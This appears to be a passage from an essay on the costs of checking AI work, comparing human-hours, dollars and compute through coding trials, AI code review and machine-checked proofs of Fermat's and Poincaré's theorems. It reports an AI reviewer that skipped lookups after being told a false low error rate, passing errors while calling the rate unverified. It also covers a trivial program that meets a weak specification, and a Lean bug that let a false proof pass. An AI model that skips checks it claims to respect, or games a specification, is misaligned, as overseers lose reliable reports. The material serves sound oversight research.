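The consultants who also received an overview of prompting finished 30 percent faster than those without AI, but they were wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for those without AI. The last column divides minutes by the share of correct answers, and the result is almost the same for all three groups, so working faster produced almost no more correct answers per hour.

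According to Lijo, physicians with AI in a trial by Goh and colleagues instead spent about two minutes longer on each case, and their scores for clinical reasoning rose by 6.5 percent. Someone who looked only at human-hours would count the consultants' result as a success and the physicians' as a failure.

### The developers who felt faster

People can misjudge their own hours badly. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 issues (bug fixes and other software changes), some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. Their estimate of the speed-up was off by about 40 percentage points.

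Lijo reproduced the 19 percent from METR's public data and showed that other summaries of the same trial give different numbers. METR had averaged the logarithms of the times, so a given percentage change in a short issue counted as much as the same change in a long one. An employer who pays for hours would want to know the change in total hours, which rose by 24 percent, or by 34 percent without adjusting for the programmers' expectation that the issues in the AI group would take longer. These estimates are very uncertain because the trial had only 16 programmers, and the interval around the 24 percent runs from 0.4 to 53 percent.

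The averages also don't show which issues AI helped with. Because each programmer did each issue only once, either with or without AI, nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the issues.

Human-hours also include time spent on fixes after review. The programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing each issue after review when they had used AI, and 9.7 minutes when they hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study that timed only the work before the code was first submitted could not have measured it.

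METR's follow-up in late 2025 showed a speedup instead of a slowdown. Lijo reports that the nine programmers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI by METR's original method, or 25 percent fewer hours in total. METR warned that selection may have distorted these results, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gain. The first trial's 19 percent slowdown describes tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. The gap between the time people believed they took and the time recorded is more likely to remain relevant, because many studies still ask people to estimate their own time.

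In GDPval, software recorded the 109 minutes of review, but the professionals themselves reported the 404 minutes spent doing the work. If those reports were 25 percent too high, the true average would be 323 minutes and the ceiling would fall from 3.7 to 3.0.

METR has since tried other ways of estimating time savings. In February 2026, it analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code, to find an upper limit on how much the agent could have helped. In May, METR (2026) surveyed people, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ a lot. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours makes it 30 times faster, but saves nothing if the chart wasn't worth making.

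Timing people directly gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates of AI ability took contractors eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR now needs much longer ones. Timing ten people on a three-month task would take two and a half years of labour to measure D for that one task.

### Whose hour it is

A senior partner's time is harder to find than an associate's. Excluding set-up, the scheme in the contract example replaces 20 associate hours with two partner hours. That is a tenfold saving if all hours count equally, but a two-and-a-half-fold saving if a partner hour counts as four associate hours, as the billing rates suggest. If the firm has so few partners that each partner hour is worth ten associate hours, the scheme saves nothing.

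An overseer can deal with this by listing hours separately for each kind of expertise, just as an operation count can list multiplications separately from oracle queries. The problem is smaller when the same kind of person does the task and grades it. GDPval's graders came from the same occupations as the people who did the tasks, so we can compare the 109 minutes spent grading with the 404 minutes spent on the task. Separate listing matters most for a scheme that sends only the hardest disputes to the best experts, because such a scheme can reduce total hours while using more of the scarcest experts' time.

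Reviewers' attention also varies. A tired reviewer who approves everything finishes sooner, so the scheme appears to use fewer human-hours. Too much trust in the AI has the same effect. Lijo tested for overtrust without fatigue by having an AI model check financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and 30 percent of the briefs had one wrong figure. The reviewer could check every figure in a brief against the source data with nine lookups.

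When Lijo told the reviewer model the true error rate, it looked something up for all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When he told it that the rate was 3 percent, it looked nothing up for 29 of the 40, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3 percent was unverified and then checked nothing. The errors came from skipped lookups, since the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

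This was a small experiment on one AI model, and people may behave differently. But it suggests that an employer could check how many human-hours are useful by putting work with known errors into the queue and recording how many of them each reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten planted errors during the first four hours of a shift and six out of ten after that. An employer that needs a miss rate of 10 percent should count four useful hours a day, although it pays for eight. Planted errors also show whether two schemes have the same miss rate.

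### Compute that costs no human time

Human-hours leave out the cost of computing. This omission hardly matters in GDPval, because GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, less than one percent of the $86 for review. But some oversight schemes use much more computing. If a scheme made GPT-5's work 60 times as expensive, roughly the ratio Guan and colleagues measured for their prover, the model would cost about $46 per task, more than half the cost of the review.

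In one part of Lijo's experiment, the omission hides pure waste. He compared two ways of producing the financial briefs, neither of which used any human-hours. In one, a cheap model wrote each brief and a stronger model checked it. In the other, the stronger model wrote the brief alone. Neither let any errors through in the 20 sets of company filings he used. The version with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, though the reviewer checked every line of every draft and found nothing to correct.

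## The case for dollar cost

People's time, computing and set-up all have prices, so an overseer can add them together in dollars. None of the other measures covers all three. In Lijo's experiment, the dollar cost shows waste that did not show up in human-hours.

Organisations also set their budgets in money. A manager with $50,000 for oversight next quarter has to decide how much to spend on reviewers and how much on computing. Counting only hours of labour or only a model's operations doesn't help with that choice, because each measure leaves out the cost of the other.

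Errors that get past a check also cost money. Measuring cost in dollars lets an overseer add the cost of those errors to the total instead of holding the miss rate fixed.

### The full sum

The full cost of one checked item is

S/N + P + V + m × H.

The first three terms are the item's share of the set-up cost, the prover's overhead and the checking cost, all in dollars. V includes the time spent investigating false alarms.

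In the last term, m is the miss rate and H is the average harm an item would do if nobody checked it. If 5 percent of software changes contain a fault, and each fault costs $10,000 to put right, H is $500. A check that misses one fault in five leaves an expected harm of $100 per change. (An overseer who compares the sum with D should also add to D the harm from errors in the overseer's own work.)

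The overseer can also use the last term to decide when to stop checking. Suppose $100 of expected harm remains, and each check costs $20 and catches half the faults that are left. The first check prevents $50 of expected harm, the second $25 and the third only $12.50, so the overseer should buy two.

Lijo gave his AI reviewer a calculation of this kind, in minutes instead of dollars. In the prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client counted as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs contained an error. The reviewer roughly followed this rule. When he truthfully told it that the error rate was 2 percent, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and when the rate was 10 percent or more, it always checked everything.

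### What AI checking costs now

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the prices of several ways to choose the best of ten attempts at the same task. The tasks come from five benchmarks of professional work, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and software patches. The same model makes and checks the attempts, without seeing the answers or the grading rules.

The paper's own system, VeriHarness, starts two separate sessions of the model. One looks for claims on which the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. The other looks for mistakes that all ten attempts share, such as a figure in the wrong currency. A third session reads both sets of findings and picks an attempt, which it can then correct.

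Voting is a poor substitute for this. On one benchmark, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34 percent of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74 percent of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47 percent of the time.

The table gives the results with Opus. A single attempt scored 49.6 points on average across the five benchmarks. The rounded costs come from ratios reported by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the first two instead of measuring them.

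| Method | Points gained over a single attempt | Cost of checking per task |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.8 | about $8 |
| One judge scores all ten attempts | 1.0 | about $8 |
| Tournament of paired comparisons | 1.7 | about $16 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier (paired comparisons on separate criteria) | 1.6 | about $8 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 4.1 | $3.92 |
| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 6.4 | about $12 |

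With the cheaper model Gemini 3.5 Flash, selection with VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task and gained 4.4 points. LLM-as-a-Verifier cost ten times as much and gained 2.3 points. The tournament also cost more than VeriHarness and gained 1.9 points.

VeriHarness is cheap partly because 86 to 91 percent of the text it reads is already cached from earlier processing, and providers charge much less for cached text. Without this discount, selection would cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus. It would still gain the most points, but with Opus it would cost more than three of its four rivals in the table.

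None of these figures includes the cost of making the ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $3.85 each. The nine extra attempts per task belong in P and cost about $35, many times the cost of selection with VeriHarness. With Flash, checking costs 33 cents per point gained for VeriHarness and about $6 for LLM-as-a-Verifier. Including the extra attempts raises these figures to about $8 and $21. The $3.85 is an average over both models, and Flash's attempts probably cost less. All the methods used the same ten attempts, so the comparison between them is fair, but someone who would otherwise make one attempt has to pay for the other nine.

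The money also buys only part of the possible improvement. A perfect selector would have gained 15.5 points with Flash and 13.5 with Opus, but VeriHarness gained less than a third of that by selection alone. On the benchmark where Zhang and colleagues made the comparison, selection with Opus gained 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts gave different answers but only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer.

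Companies also sell AI checking by the review. *Code Review*, the help page for Anthropic's AI code reviewer, lists averages of $15 to $25 and 20 minutes per review. Several AI agents look for different kinds of fault in a proposed software change, and a further step filters out false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of changes at the company that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. A person still has to approve each change, so V includes that person's time as well as the price of the review.

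Bugbot, a competing AI reviewer from Cursor, costs far less, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50 per review according to *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026). Before merging a change, developers fix 80 percent of the bugs Bugbot finds, and a more thorough setting finds 35 percent more bugs.

These figures describe the faults that the reviewers found. Neither company gives the share they missed, which a buyer would need to choose between the two reviews. If H is $500, paying $20 instead of $1.25 is worthwhile only when the more expensive review's miss rate is at least 3.75 percentage points lower.

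A spending cap can make checking look cheaper than it is. Once an organisation reaches its monthly cap for Code Review, the service skips further reviews, and unreviewed changes can still go ahead. A team with a cap of $2,000 and 150 changes a month would get about 100 reviews at $20 each. Its average spending per change would fall to $13.33, but 50 changes would get no AI review. Someone who looked only at V would record this drop as a saving.

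### Two schemes in opposite order

Suppose a company can check software changes in two ways. In the first, a panel of AI reviewers argues over each change and leaves a developer one disputed point to settle. In the second, a single AI reviewer writes notes, and the developer uses them while reading the whole change. The token counts and the developer's minutes are invented, and both schemes have the same miss rate and no set-up cost.

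Dollar cost uses real prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. In May 2025, the median American software developer earned $65.38 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| | Panel | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 6 million | 200,000 |
| Tokens written | 500,000 | 10,000 |
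| Cost of AI | $68.00 | $2.00 |
| Developer's time | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Developer's wages | $10.90 | $49.04 |
| Total | $78.90 | $51.04 |

The panel uses less than a quarter of the human time that the notes do but costs 55 percent more. A company with too few developers would prefer the panel, and one with a tight budget would prefer the notes.

The panel would be cheaper in dollars too if an hour of the developer's time cost more than about $113. The Bureau's wage figure excludes employer-paid benefits, but these and other overheads would have to add 73 percent to the wage to make the panel cheaper.

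Caching could reverse it much more easily. Fable 5.2 costs only $0.20 per million tokens for text that it reads from the cache. If 90 percent of the text the panel reads came from the cache, as in VeriHarness, the panel's AI cost would fall from $68 to about $26, ignoring a small charge for storing the text. The panel would then cost about $37 in total and would win on both measures. Human-hours would not change, because the reviewers would do the same work and the developer would spend the same ten minutes.

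### What prices leave out

A customer pays the list price for a model, but a company that checks work with its own model pays only for the computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, so the $8.945 billion expense was about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. This company-wide figure is only a rough guide to the cost of one review. But if running Fable 5.2 cost Anthropic 55 percent of the list price, the panel without caching would cost it about $48 and the notes about $50. Anthropic would then choose the panel, while its customers would choose the notes.

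That is no reason to abandon dollars, since each would be comparing what it actually pays. But if the provider is short of computing power and could have sold the computing the panel uses to a customer, running the panel costs it the lost sale, which is closer to the list price.

Subscriptions cause a different problem, because an extra review can seem free. Until 2026, Bugbot cost $40 a month per user, so the price per review fell from $4 for someone who ran ten a month to 40 cents for someone who ran 100. Even now, a subscriber may not see a price for each review. In *Rate card for Bugbot Usage-based Pricing and Effort settings not visible*, a customer, nerdimite, asked on Cursor's forum where to find the rates. Someone replied that reviews first draw on the usage included in the customer's plan, and that the pricing page does not break down the cost per review.

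The remedy is to record the tokens and multiply them by the list price. Lijo ran the 540 sessions of his experiment on his own subscription, but reported that they would have cost $9.27 at list price. Anthropic's per-project cost breakdown for Code Review customers uses list prices before discounts, so it can differ from the invoice. Companies sometimes need both figures, because the list price is better for comparing schemes and the invoice shows what they spent.

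The harm from a security hole or misleading legal advice is much harder to price than tokens. Often, though, an overseer only needs to know whether the harm is above or below some threshold. Suppose the panel misses 10 percent of faults and the notes miss 20 percent. At the full token price, the panel costs $27.86 more per change, so it is the better choice if H is more than about $279. If 5 percent of changes are faulty, a fault has to cost more than about $5,600. An overseer who doesn't know whether a typical fault costs $20,000 or $200,000 can still choose the panel.

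Lijo calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost and calculates it in minutes, dividing the time a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through. For the consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly, it is about 48 minutes. The tool was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer faster than that, and he doubts many clients would accept those terms.

The threshold helps less when the harm falls on outsiders. A company that counted only its own losses would have set H close to zero for the false tip in Philadelphia, because the police would have done most of the wasted work. The threshold also helps less with catastrophes, because the expected harm depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If an error would cost $1 trillion, and the chance that it happens and gets past oversight is somewhere between one in a billion and one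 in a million, the expected harm is anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million.

A dollar total can also look affordable when nobody is free to do the work. In the contract example, the senior partner has time for 15 contracts a week, but two hours on a sixteenth would still cost only $1,200 on paper. An economist would answer that $600 an hour is the wrong price, and that the company should use the value of whatever the partner would give up. If that were $2,500 an hour, the partner's review would cost $5,000, and paying an associate $3,000 to read the whole contract would be cheaper.

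This correction works, but the company can make it only after noticing that the partner has run out of time, which requires counting the partner's hours. For some specialised work, there may be no second expert to hire at any price before the deadline.

Lijo keeps minutes and dollars in separate columns because the conversion rate between them depends on who is paying, and he thinks a benchmark should not assume it. GDPval did assume one, using median wages. Readers need both columns to apply a different wage, because they cannot recover the minutes and dollars from a total. The panel's $78.90, for example, could also be the price of 72 minutes of a developer's time with no AI.

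His rule suits published results, but an overseer choosing between the panel and the notes has to weigh the two columns against each other. With both columns, the overseer only has to decide whether an hour of the developer's time is worth more than $113, and doesn't need an exact value for it.

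## Who pays to make work checkable, as seen in machine-checked proofs

Each of the five measures can cover the verifier's costs alone or everyone's. When a journal receives a proof that a computer can check, checking it takes the editor very little effort. The author has already put far more effort into writing it in that form, which is prover overhead, P. Other people spent years building the software and library of definitions that the proof relies on, which is set-up cost, S. An editor with many submissions might reasonably count only the checking, V. A company that owns both the AI that writes the proofs and the computers that check them has to pay for all three.

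Interactive proofs raise the same problem, since Guan and colleagues' prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. In machine-checked proofs, the gap between P and V can be much wider.

### What the kernel checks

Lean is a proof assistant. A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from a definition: a number a is even if a = k + k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are a = k + k and b = m + m, rearranging their sum gives a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), so the sum is even. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

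People rarely write out every step of a machine-checked proof, and instead use commands called tactics, which search for the steps and fill them in. A bug in a tactic doesn't endanger the result, because the kernel checks the finished proof. The same is true when an AI writes the proof, even if the AI is dishonest. For errors of logic, the miss rate therefore depends on the checking software, not on the prover.

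The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what people intend. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a customer list, with a proof that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The kernel would accept the proof, so a person would have to notice that the statement doesn't require the output to contain the customers.

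A proof can also rest on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms, including one that lets a proof choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author could add a fourth that assumes the conclusion, so Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in an earlier version. In August 2026 Claude wrote a version of the proof that Lean can check, and Anthropic released it in September.

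Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so almost all of Claude's work counts as prover overhead. The table compares that overhead with the cost of checking the result. Its figures come mainly from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, and the $300,000 comes from The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The price of checking assumes an invented rate of five cents per hour on one processor core.

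| Measure | Making the proof checkable (P) | Checking it (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic complexity | does not apply to a single theorem | does not apply to a single theorem |
| Operations | about 6 billion tokens written, for 13 million lines of Lean | no published count |
| Wall-clock time | 11 days | 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores |
| Human-hours | occasional comments and a one-line goal | reading one line and running the tools |
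| Dollars | about $300,000 at list price | about $28 |

The checking time comes from Claude's own assessment of the project and covers a complete build. During a build, Lean runs the tactics and compiles the files as well as checking the proofs, so the kernel's proof checking must take only part of that time, but Anthropic doesn't report it separately. Even if the whole build is counted as checking, writing the proof took about 45 times as long and cost roughly 10,000 times as much.

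The Next Web got the $300,000 figure by multiplying six billion tokens by $50 per million, the list price of Claude Fable 5.1. Nobody paid that amount, because Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable. The figure also leaves out the text the agents read.

People needed to write only one line because the theorem is about whole numbers, addition and powers, which Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines. Anyone who knows those definitions can see that the line is Fermat's claim. The 29,511 theorems in the finished proof include many deep statements about modern number theory, but a reader can trust the last theorem without checking what the others mean.

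Mistakes in these intermediate statements waste effort but can't make the final theorem wrong, because the kernel rejects any proof of a false statement. On the last day, for example, one agent approved a false lemma in review. Before anyone had tried to write a proof, another agent worked through a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample. Such errors increase P but not the miss rate.

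After the last piece was proved, the proof still needed an end-to-end check, because the agents had used Prove2Me, a platform that compiles each theorem separately and assumes the statements that theorem depends on. One agent told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, and the day after that it built them all as a single project.

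Prove2Me is also part of the set-up cost. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well. The platform, which a group at Columbia University designed, keeps a graph of which statements depend on which. The proof also relies on Mathlib, which volunteers built over many years, and adapts 106 files from two earlier projects on the theorem. The $300,000 covers none of this. But much of S is reusable. With three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me, Anthropic researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, in only three days.

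The proof also needs upkeep, which belongs to neither P nor S. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26 percent of its files, and 19 percent needed individual repair. Anyone who wants the proof to work with future versions of Lean will have to make such repairs again.

### A shorter proof, from a bug

The security company Trail of Bits found a way to make Lean accept Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. It usually works from the logical definition, but a faster command, `native_decide`, compiles the expression and runs it as machine code. Both methods should always give the same result.

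The function's logical definition did not match its compiled code. The function cuts a piece out of a text. For a single byte at an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it contained words, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

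The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it was not in the kernel. A proof that uses `native_decide` also relies on the compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the axioms behind the false proof would have seen four instead of three. Anthropic's build of the real proof fails unless the list contains exactly the standard three, so this trick would not have worked there. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and the rest five days later.

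The episode shows why V has to include more than waiting for a success message. Lean's *Comparator* checks proofs from untrusted sources. In the Fermat project, it compared the theorem with a reference statement, confirmed that the proof used no extra axioms and reran the whole proof through the kernel. Comparator can also use nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, which accepted every part of Claude's proof too.

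With two kernels, a false step gets through only if both programs accept it. This protects against a programming mistake in one kernel, but less against a mistake in the logical rules both follow. It doesn't protect against a wrong statement, because both kernels check the same one. A second kernel adds computing to V but almost no human time, so it is an easy precaution when a result matters.

Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem. According to The Next Web, he compiled the code himself, ran the standard checking tool and asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 of the 13 million lines. Buzzard read them and found that they defined a harmless convenience.

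### Ninety statements for the Poincaré conjecture

In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, that a finite three-dimensional space without edges can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) reports that formalizing the result in Lean cost about $25,000: $20,000 for AI subscriptions and $5,000 for servers, used mostly for compiling.

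The $25,000 bill for AI and servers doesn't include anyone's pay. Three engineers with mathematical training began preparing in May 2026, alongside a group of mathematicians. They first tried to formalise large parts of the background textbooks, which produced about 500,000 lines of Lean, but progress was slow. In September they started again with about 90 milestones, each with an exact Lean statement, and finished the main work in a little over two weeks. If the engineers spent half their time on the project for five months, they worked a combined 7.5 months. At an invented salary of $5,000 a month, their pay would be $37,500, one and a half times the AI and server bill.

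Mathematicians reviewed each milestone in two passes. They first compared the written statement with the textbook and with what later milestones would need. They then checked the statement as Lean had interpreted it for assumptions not visible in the source code. One milestone, about comparing families of curves, needed a surface connecting two loops, but its assumptions did not guarantee that one existed, so the mathematicians added that assumption.

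Most of this review belongs in P, even though it looks like checking. To trust the result, a reader only has to check the final statement, which is about a dozen lines long and uses only Mathlib's definitions. The agents could in principle have proved it through milestones that nobody had read, as Claude largely did with Fermat's theorem. The review mainly kept them from building on unsuitable definitions. Zhang and colleagues had previously reviewed Lean code after the agents wrote it, too late to influence the work. Counting only V would miss nearly all of this expert labour.

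### When people have not yet checked the statements

Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, used AI to formalise 20 papers in economics and computation without writing any Lean by hand. By June 5, 13 papers were finished and about five more were in progress. The tokens used by then cost $16,416 at list price, or about $900 per paper, counting those in progress.

Garg didn't pay that, because OpenAI provided a subscription that normally costs $200 a month. A paper used about a week of its allowance, worth around $46. Garg writes that the project fits an academic budget only because OpenAI subsidises the tokens heavily. In this case OpenAI, which sells the prover, bore most of the prover's costs.

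These figures greatly change the comparison between Fermat and Poincaré. The Poincaré team also used subscriptions, and if it got the same discount, its $20,000 bought tokens worth about $400,000 at list price. The Fermat figure is probably too low as well, because it counts only the text the agents wrote. In EconCSLib, writing accounted for about an eighth of the list cost and reading for the rest. With the same proportions, the Fermat run would have cost about $2.4 million. Both estimates are rough, since the projects used different models and OpenAI's allowances vary. Even so, the twelvefold gap between $300,000 and $25,000 is a poor guide to which proof took more work.

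Lean has checked the proofs in the 20 papers, but people have hardly begun to check the statements. For each paper, the AI agent puts the definitions and theorem statements into one short file so that a reader can compare them with the original. Garg built a dashboard for these comparisons but reports that people have used it little.

In the meantime, AI models do the comparison. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation without seeing the paper, and another judges whether the translation matches the original. The test is sensible, but the models may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the Lean. Most of the errors Garg has found so far were in translation. For example, a Lean statement might assume something that the paper proves.

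Reading a theorem's statement is often not enough either. One theorem in the collection is that a certain quantity is convex, and a reader has to look up how the library defines "convex" to know what Lean has proved. Another uses a six-line definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and Garg admits to not knowing at a glance whether the definition is right.

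Suppose a paper has 30 definitions and theorems, and an economist who can read Lean spends ten minutes checking each. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the review costs $500. That is less than the $900 of tokens at list price but more than ten times the price of a week's subscription. For someone who pays the subscription price, the human check would make up most of the cost of a trustworthy result.

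Fermat's theorem avoids this problem because its statement uses only familiar ideas. An economics paper defines its own markets, strategies and payments, and most tasks that a company would give an AI system also involve their own definitions. Proving that a payment program is correct requires an exact specification of what the program should do, and reviewing that specification can take longer than reviewing the code.

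Sometimes nobody has written such an account. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) starts from a widely used part of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Isabelle gives each part of a formula a type, such as "whole number", and this part of the program decides which types to show when it displays the formula. It had a bug that left out types a reader needed, but nobody had stated exactly what it was supposed to guarantee.

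Kappelmann and colleagues decided that Isabelle must be able to recover the original formula from the displayed one, and that no displayed type may be unnecessary. A human expert and an AI agent each wrote a pen-and-paper proof, and a second agent translated both into Isabelle. The researchers wrote none of the Isabelle code, but they reviewed the AI's drafts and corrected its approach. One of them also noticed that the core of the algorithm was a case of a standard problem, which let the agent prove a more general result. Most of the remaining human time went into deciding what to prove and whether the AI had proved it.

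### When checking takes longer than solving

V sometimes exceeds D even without counting P and S. *Schur Number Five* (Marijn Heule, 2018) showed that five colours are enough to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 160 so that no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour, but not enough for the numbers from 1 to 161. Ruling out every colouring up to 161 took about 14 CPU-years, where one CPU-year is a processor core running for a year. The proof filled two petabytes, and checking it took 36 CPU-years.

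Checking took more than two and a half times as much computing as solving. It was still worthwhile, because the solver was large and heavily optimised, while the checker was a simpler program that people had formally proved correct. Running the solver a second time would have taken less computing, but it could have repeated the same mistake. The comparison is different in human-hours, since a mathematician could not have examined two petabytes by hand.

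Work can also shift between the solver and the checker. The solver records its conclusions but omits most of the reasons, so the checker has to reconstruct them. If the solver recorded its reasons, it would do more work and the checker would do less. Someone who counts only V would always prefer this, even if it added more work for the solver than it removed for the checker.

### One reader or many

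The best argument for leaving out P is that a prover pays it once, while any number of people can use the result. Suppose R people would each spend D on checking a proof by hand. Setting S aside, a machine-checked version saves money overall when

P + R × V < R × D, which is the same as R > P / (D − V).

If P is $300,000, V is $30 and D is $30,000, an invented figure for three months of a mathematician's time, the machine-checked version saves money once at least eleven readers check the proof. Split among a million readers, P would be 30 cents each. But mathematicians usually rely on a few referees to check a proof. With three referees, the machine-checked version would cost more than three times as much as it saved.

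An AI company that oversees its own models is usually the only reader of each piece of work. R is then 1, and the company pays P itself, so it has no reason to leave P out. A customer who buys checked work from another company also pays for P in the price.

The case for counting only V is stronger when the verifier can have someone else do the work of making a result checkable. A conference could require authors to submit machine-checked proofs, which Garg imagines could happen as early as 2027. Reviewers would then have to read only the statements. The requirement would also discourage people from submitting large numbers of unchecked AI-written proofs. Authors would have to do the extra work, which is easier for those with generous AI subscriptions. Even before AI could write most of the formal text, Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, used case studies to argue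 that this work was often manageable for authors.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, goes further, claiming that machine checking is now worth its cost even when one person bears all of it. In five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, he directed five AI agents as they built a compiler, the software to run programs and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. He reviewed none of the proofs. He thinks the kernel made so much AI work usable, because one person could not have read it all. If he is right, comparing P with the cost of the same work without proofs is misleading, since the unproved work would have been worth much less.

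He also found a way to make statements easier to review. With each proof, the agents supply a simpler statement, which he calls a certificate, and the kernel checks that it follows from the full statement. A certificate might state only that a program gives a particular output for a particular input. A reader who understands only the certificate can therefore underestimate what the agents proved but cannot overestimate it.

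Hickey does not claim that his way of working is typical or would succeed for other people, and a single project cannot show how well he would have done without the kernel. A person still has to decide what the specification should require and whether the proved statement means what it seems to mean.

The kernel's checks also covered only part of the hardware. In the first design he submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, came from descriptions that the kernel had checked. AI agents wrote the rest directly. Other tools checked the steps from the kernel-checked descriptions to the final circuit.

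Because the kernel had to accept every proof, no incorrect proof entered the project's records. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught 255 other errors, including outdated citations and measurements whose scope people could have overestimated.

Hickey spent about fifteen years building formal reasoning systems before AI could write proofs. Someone without that training would first have to learn to write a specification and to judge whether a formal statement captures it. The five weeks don't include that training, which is part of S.

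## Whether costs can be compared when the errors missed differ

A Lean kernel checks every step of a proof, so the user doesn't have to decide how thorough the check should be. Most other checks miss more errors when people spend less time or money on them. If a company cuts its review time from 109 minutes to 50, it may have found a better method or its reviewers may be reading less carefully, and the time alone doesn't show which. GDPval's figures have the same problem because, as Lijo points out, the benchmark's formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and nobody measured how many they let through.

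### Repeating an independent check

Theorists can compare two protocols with different miss rates because they can repeat the weaker one until it misses as little as the stronger. Suppose one run costs c dollars and misses wrong work with probability m. The verifier runs it k times, making fresh random choices each time, and rejects the work if any run fails. The total cost is k × c, and the miss rate is mᵏ. To reach a miss rate of ε, the verifier needs

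k = ln ε / ln m

runs, rounded up. Suppose protocol A costs $1 per run and misses half of all wrong work, while protocol B costs $5 and misses one piece in 100. To reach a miss rate of one in a million, the verifier needs 20 runs of A, for $20, or three runs of B, for $15. B is therefore cheaper, although each run costs five times as much. Apart from rounding, B wins at any other target too, because c / ln(1/m) is smaller for B. Li and colleagues used the same rule when they repeated a debate 293 times to raise its catch rate from 1/64 to 99 percent.

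The rule works because the randomness comes from the verifier. In Freivalds' check, the verifier draws its random numbers after the product arrives, so a dishonest prover can't tailor a wrong product to them.

Correct work also has to pass every run of the check. A correct matrix product always does, but if correct work failed each run 1 percent of the time, the verifier would reject 18 percent of it over 20 runs.

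### Checks that share blind spots

People and AI models find some errors much harder to notice than others. The table gives the share of wrong work that passes every check for three invented reviewers who each miss half of the wrong work on a single reading.

| Number of checks | Misses every error half the time | Misses half the errors 90% of the time and the rest 10% | Always misses half the errors and never the rest |
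|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 6.1% | 50% |

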